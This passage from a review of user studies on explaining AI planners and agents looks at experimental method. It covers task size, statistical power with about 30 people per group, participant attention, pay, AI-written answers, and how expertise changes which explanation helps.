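These percentages average about 45% and 57%, lower than the overall figures, possibly because the researchers treated "unsure" answers differently. Either way, readers had the most difficulty recognising the explanations for non-experts, probably partly because the language model repeated technical terms from the planner's output, such as "Pareto optimality". Even a short, casual explanation is unsuitable for beginners if they have to know the planner's vocabulary to understand it.

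The test does not show how well any audience understood the explanations. All five readers were computer scientists, so they could only guess what non-experts or finance staff would find helpful. Even if they had identified the intended audience of every explanation, the explanations might not have helped those audiences judge a plan.

### What preferences can tell a designer

Preference studies are an easy way to find problems with an explanation before testing it properly. The comments in the 2024 study show that people object to repetition and want explanations to include the rules that connect facts to a conclusion. The questions from the 2021 study suggest that a planner should be ready to justify individual actions.

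But people can't tell when an explanation leaves out a condition they don't know about. They may also prefer an explanation that leads them to miss more mistakes, as most people did with the photographs of food.

Researchers could use the delivery task to test what people can do after reading an explanation. They could tell one group only that the meat would spoil in the large truck, and tell another group that the truck is also too heavy for the bridge. Both groups would then predict what would happen if engineers strengthened the bridge. The correct answer is that the large truck could make the delivery, but the drive would take 35 minutes, compared with 25 in the refrigerated truck. To test error finding, the researchers could show both groups a plan that sends the large truck over the existing bridge. People who had heard only about the meat would have no reason to object, even if they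 had found their explanation satisfying.

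## How far do results from small tasks and novices carry?

The meat delivery task has only three locations, so researchers can easily work out the right answer to any question about it. Most experiments on plan explanations use similarly simple tasks, and most of their participants have never used the planner. The results are reasonable evidence about newcomers who read short plans, but much weaker evidence about long plans or experienced users. Most of the experiments were also too small to detect modest benefits.

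The table compares the main experiments. In one of them, reported in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built a house with an AI teammate in the video game Minecraft. "Crowdworkers" are people who do paid tasks through websites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

| Study and task | Possible actions or length | Participants and preparation | People per group | Errors present | Main outcomes |
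|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: tank game | 4 targets, 14 decisions | 124 students, none in computer science; 20-minute tutorial | About 31 | One unplanned flaw in the agent | Description, prediction |
| Madumal and colleagues: StarCraft II | 4 actions, 8 predictions | 120 crowdworkers; practice at recognising actions | 30 | None to find | Prediction, trust |
| Khanna and colleagues: StarCraft II | 5 actions shown at each of 2 decisions | 65 strategy-game players, none with an AI class | 33 and 32 | 10 bugs, some exaggerated | Error finding |
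| Koujalgi and colleagues: board game | 36 squares, 4 predictions | 86 people, none studying computer science | About 11 | None to find | Prediction |
| Chakraborti and colleagues: robot routes | 12 maps | 27 people, mostly men, aged 19 to 31 | Everyone saw a mixture | Some costly plans, none that would fail | Judging plans |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues (2019): Mars rover | 30 actions | 150 people, with some facts hidden from them | 30 | 2 random actions | Error finding, workload |
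| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024): vehicle control | 2 vehicles, 200 missions | 131 students; 20 practice missions | 131 in all | 25% of recommendations | Accepting and rejecting advice |
| Wang and colleagues (2018): scouting robot | 2 choices, 120 buildings | 61 students at a military school | Everyone used both versions | 3 in every 15 buildings | Decisions, trust, diagnosis |
| Edmonds and colleagues: bottle opening | 8 actions | 150 people, who watched two videos | About 30 | One failed attempt | Prediction, trust |
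| Eifler and colleagues (2022): choosing goals | 13 to 15 goals | 100 crowdworkers for each task | 50 | None | Plan improvement |
| Fouilhé and colleagues: family schedule | 19 goals | 131 crowdworkers; video and 10 minutes' practice | 65 and 66 | None | Plan improvement |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study: web research | Open-ended | 12 technology employees with some experience of agents | Everyone used both versions | Half of the answers | Error finding, confidence |
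| Paleja and colleagues: Minecraft house | 89 objects | 30 people with at least 20 hours' play; built the house alone first | Everyone used all three versions | None to find | Building time, ratings |

Few of these experiments combine realistic errors with many participants. The agent in the web research study made all the mistakes itself, but that study had the fewest participants.

### Why the tasks are small

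StarCraft II allows roughly 10²⁶ actions at each step, and in earlier studies, people watching such games noticed different decisions from one another. The tank game had only four possible targets, so Anderson and colleagues could ask everyone the same question and mark the answers. Koujalgi and colleagues also started with small sets of actions because such sets are easier to control and explain.

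Detailed explanations can do better with short plans because they are quicker to read. If a person needs 10 seconds to check each row of the delivery robot's table, checking all eight actions takes 80 seconds. A plan with 80 actions would take more than 13 minutes, and the faulty step would be one row among 80. A three-step summary would take about half a minute in both cases. The full table might therefore do better than the summary in an experiment with the short plan but still be a poor choice for the long one.

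Easy predictions have the opposite effect, because people can get them right without an explanation. A detailed explanation then takes up their time but cannot raise their scores, as with the ceiling effects in the tank game.

A convenient task can also make the explanations themselves more accurate. Madumal and colleagues tested their causal equations in StarCraft II and five other environments, then showed people explanations only for StarCraft II, where the equations worked best. The linear equations predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in that game, but between 56.9% and 83.8% in the other environments, with the lowest accuracy for a simulated walking robot whose movements were continuous. Size alone does not explain the difference, since some of the other environments had fewer variables. The researchers attribute the good result to the game's clear causal structure. In a less orderly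 task, a more detailed explanation might also contain more mistakes.

Tasks with one right answer also leave out a part of real supervision, deciding what counts as a good result. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several people changed their goals while the agent worked, for example by adding food to an order after seeing the menu. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Their later studies used questions with definite answers. A detailed trace might still help people notice an assumption they would have made differently, but tests with fixed answers measure little of this benefit.

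### What 30 people per group can detect

Groups of about 30 people are common in these experiments. The difference that groups of this size can detect is easiest to express in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores vary. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result when a difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

For two groups of *n* people and the usual threshold of .05, the smallest difference that gives 80% power is approximately

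*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ *n*).

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. They add up to 2.80, so with 30 people in each group, *d* is 2.80 × 0.258, or about 0.72. A standard *t*-test also has to estimate the standard deviation from the data, which raises the figure to about 0.74. With a difference that large, the average person in the better group outscores about 77% of the other group.

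| Real difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 30 per group | People per group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 394 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 176 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 64 |
| 0.74 | 80% | 30 |

A study with 30 people per group would fail to detect a benefit of half a standard deviation slightly more than half the time. A null result from such a study is some evidence against a very large benefit, but it gives almost no evidence about whether there is a modest one.

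In the StarCraft II comparison of abstract and detailed explanations, for example, scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, judging from the width of the interval for the difference. The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, equivalent to one extra correct prediction out of eight. If the real difference were the observed 0.73 points, a study of this size would detect it about one time in six. Reaching 80% power would take about 225 people in each group, even without adjusting for the other comparisons.

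Significant results from small groups can also overstate the benefit. With 30 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, every significant result in its favour will overstate it by more than 70%. Some of the large gains in earlier experiments may therefore shrink when researchers repeat the experiments with more people.

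Unequal groups reduce power further. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that grouped details, removed them, did both or did neither. Random assignment put 19, 15, 44 and 19 people in these groups, respectively. Comparing a group of 15 with a group of 19 gives 80% power only if the true difference is at least about one standard deviation. The study found no difference in how useful people rated the explanations, but it could easily have missed one.

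Researchers can detect smaller differences with the same number of people if everyone uses both versions of an explanation, because this removes stable differences between people from the comparison. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a study with 30 people can detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. But the first explanation may affect how people read the second.

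Very small studies can still reveal problems. Zhang and colleagues justify their sample of eight by arguing that in qualitative research, participants' expertise matters more than how many there are. That is reasonable when the aim is to learn what confuses experts, but eight people cannot reliably show which explanation leads to better predictions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled study had low power and report effect sizes with intervals to show how uncertain the results are.

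### Attention, pay and AI-written answers

Someone who ignores an explanation cannot benefit from it, so inattentive participants tend to make real differences harder to detect. If a detailed explanation improves readers' scores by 0.5 standard deviations but one person in five ignores it, the average benefit falls to about 0.4, and the number of people needed in each group to detect it rises from 64 to 100.

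Online researchers often exclude people who show signs of inattention:

- Madumal and colleagues removed people who spent only a few seconds on the explanations and tasks, or who justified their predictions with gibberish or one or two words.
- Blom and colleagues removed 12 of 123 people for nonsensical answers or unusual completion times.
- Sreedharan and colleagues kept 60 valid responses from 75 people after a control question in one of their preference surveys.
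- *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* omitted six people from its preliminary study of how people explain an agent.

These checks catch careless answers but miss people who skim the explanation and write a plausible sentence. Exclusions can also bias the comparison if they depend on what people did after seeing an explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues kept only people who finished, tried at least two sets of goals and used the explanation tool. They applied the same rules to both groups, but if more people gave up on one version, those who remained in that group might have been unusually patient.

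*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), a study of robot navigation plans, recruited 106 crowdworkers who had each completed more than 50,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. They also had to pass a test of whether they could judge plans by a given set of preferences. This screening probably improved the data, but people who have done 50,000 online tasks are not typical newcomers, and the test may also have screened out the people who most need an explanation.

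Paying participants according to performance can encourage careful work. Fouilhé and colleagues paid £4.20 for a study of about half an hour, plus up to £5 for a good plan. Madumal and colleagues report paying $8.50 for about 40 minutes and mention no bonus. Even a generous bonus differs from real responsibility, because a participant who approves a bad plan loses only a few pounds and harms nobody.

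Participants in online studies can now paste an explanation and a question into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own. The study would then partly measure how well chatbots answer questions about the explanation. Checks for gibberish or very short answers would not reveal this. Written reasons and text-based plans are especially easy to copy. Laboratory experiments, such as the tank study, are better protected because researchers can watch participants. It is unclear how much AI-written answers have affected studies of plan explanations.

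### When newcomers are the right participants

Testing novices makes sense if novices will use the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people online because its explanations are for people who are not AI experts. People who buy a household robot will also be novices when they first have to decide whether to trust it. Its designers would learn little about these customers from an experiment with professional roboticists.

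Someone can lack expertise in AI and still know the task well. A warehouse supervisor, for example, may know which aisles are too narrow for a robot. Most participants in these experiments were new to both the planner and the task. Their results can show how a customer might manage on the first day, but they are a poor guide to how the supervisor would do, because the supervisor could recognise a false condition in a detailed plan.

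Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' experience with StarCraft II and their prediction scores (p = .45). This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because participants rated their experience at only about 2 out of 5 on average and, as the researchers note, the scenario differed from the standard game.

### Explanations that slowed skilled players down

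In the experiments by Paleja and colleagues, expertise seems to have changed which explanation was best. In the game, the AI teammate gathered materials and made some of the parts, while the person could gather materials and did all the building. The AI's explanations appeared on the screen during play, either as a short phrase giving its current decision or as a decision tree that also showed the conditions behind the decision and the alternatives.

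In the first experiment, 48 people watched about 10 minutes of play with each explanation and 10 minutes with none. The researchers interrupted them every two minutes with questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the teammate made decisions. On questions about its future behaviour, including its next action, only the decision tree was significantly better than no explanation (p < .05).

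In the second experiment, 30 people had to play, and the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how long each took to build the house alone. The novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with either the decision tree or no explanation. The experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when they saw how the AI inferred their actions as well as how it chose its own.

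The decision tree had helped observers predict the teammate, but it did not help players finish sooner, probably because reading it took attention away from building. Tests where people only watch may therefore overstate how useful a detailed explanation is during fast work. Players also thought the teammate with the decision tree was more intelligent than the one without explanations, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

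The evidence about expertise is less secure. The researchers divided the players into "novices" and "experts" after noticing two clusters in their building times. They used times from before anyone saw an explanation, which is better than dividing people by their later results, but the groups were small. The test of whether explanations slowed experts appears to treat two results from each person as independent (*t*(33) = 2.09). Even the novices had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, so the comparison is between slower and faster players.

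The phrase and the tree also differed in form, and Paleja and colleagues did not vary the size of the tree. An expert who can pause to inspect a plan might still benefit from detail that distracts during a game.

### What motion-planning experts ask for

Specialists who work on planners may want explanations for different reasons. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 people with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. A motion planner calculates how a robot should move its body and joints, for example to reach a shelf without hitting a table.

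The researchers showed experts several explanations and asked for criticism. According to one explanation, a planner had chosen an inferior path because it had too little computing time, and would have found the better path with more than 30 seconds. Three experts wanted to know why the better path took longer to find. One commented that running time is "usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem".

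Another explanation for a failure was that limits on the robot's speed, its target and collisions conflicted. Three experts wanted to know why they did. Across the whole survey, seven of the 29 respondents wanted explanations to suggest what to change.

The experts also cared about which details an explanation included. One suggested saying how far the target was beyond the arm's reach instead of listing the conflicting limits. Two worried about how much to reveal, since many combinations of limits may be impossible to meet together. Another thought that comparing the costs of two paths would be useful to a new user but trivial to an expert. The defence experts in Blom and colleagues' study similarly objected to obvious facts but valued a definition they needed.

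The experts' answers also depended on the question. They gave most of their explanations about the planning method, such as its settings, when Brandão and colleagues asked why planners typically fail or produce unexpected movements. When the researchers asked which explanations would be useful, many answers described the problem, such as a cluttered room or an object that was too far away. Even experts may therefore find a simple description of the problem more useful than an account of the algorithm.

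The survey had no novices for comparison. Most participants were academic researchers, and they were particularly interested in debugging. A supervisor who cannot change the planner's settings would have little use for advice about them. The results are useful for deciding what to test with experts, but the survey did not test whether deeper explanations, or any others, improved the experts' work.

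### Everyday and repeated use

Evidence from everyday work is mostly about how people oversee agents. It does not compare levels of detail, so it cannot show whether shorter or fuller explanations would have helped. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise interviews with 17 developers who oversaw coding agents using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything. In another study they cite, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced.

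Still, these reports are a reason to doubt that people would read a detailed explanation as carefully at work as in an experiment. One participant in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected to check only some of the listed requirements in daily life because there were too many.

The experiments mostly test people on their first encounter with an explanation. In the StarCraft II study, the clips that participants could ask about before the prediction test totaled only 75 seconds of play. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that 14 decisions may have been too few for people to understand the tank agent.

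With practice, people might learn to read a complicated display quickly, which would make detail more useful. They might instead learn how the planner usually behaves and need less explanation, or stop reading explanations after a long run of good plans. Participants in the first web-agent study expected that, with more time, they would learn what the agent could do and where to focus their checks. If they are right, the explanation that works best for a new user may be too long for that user a month later.
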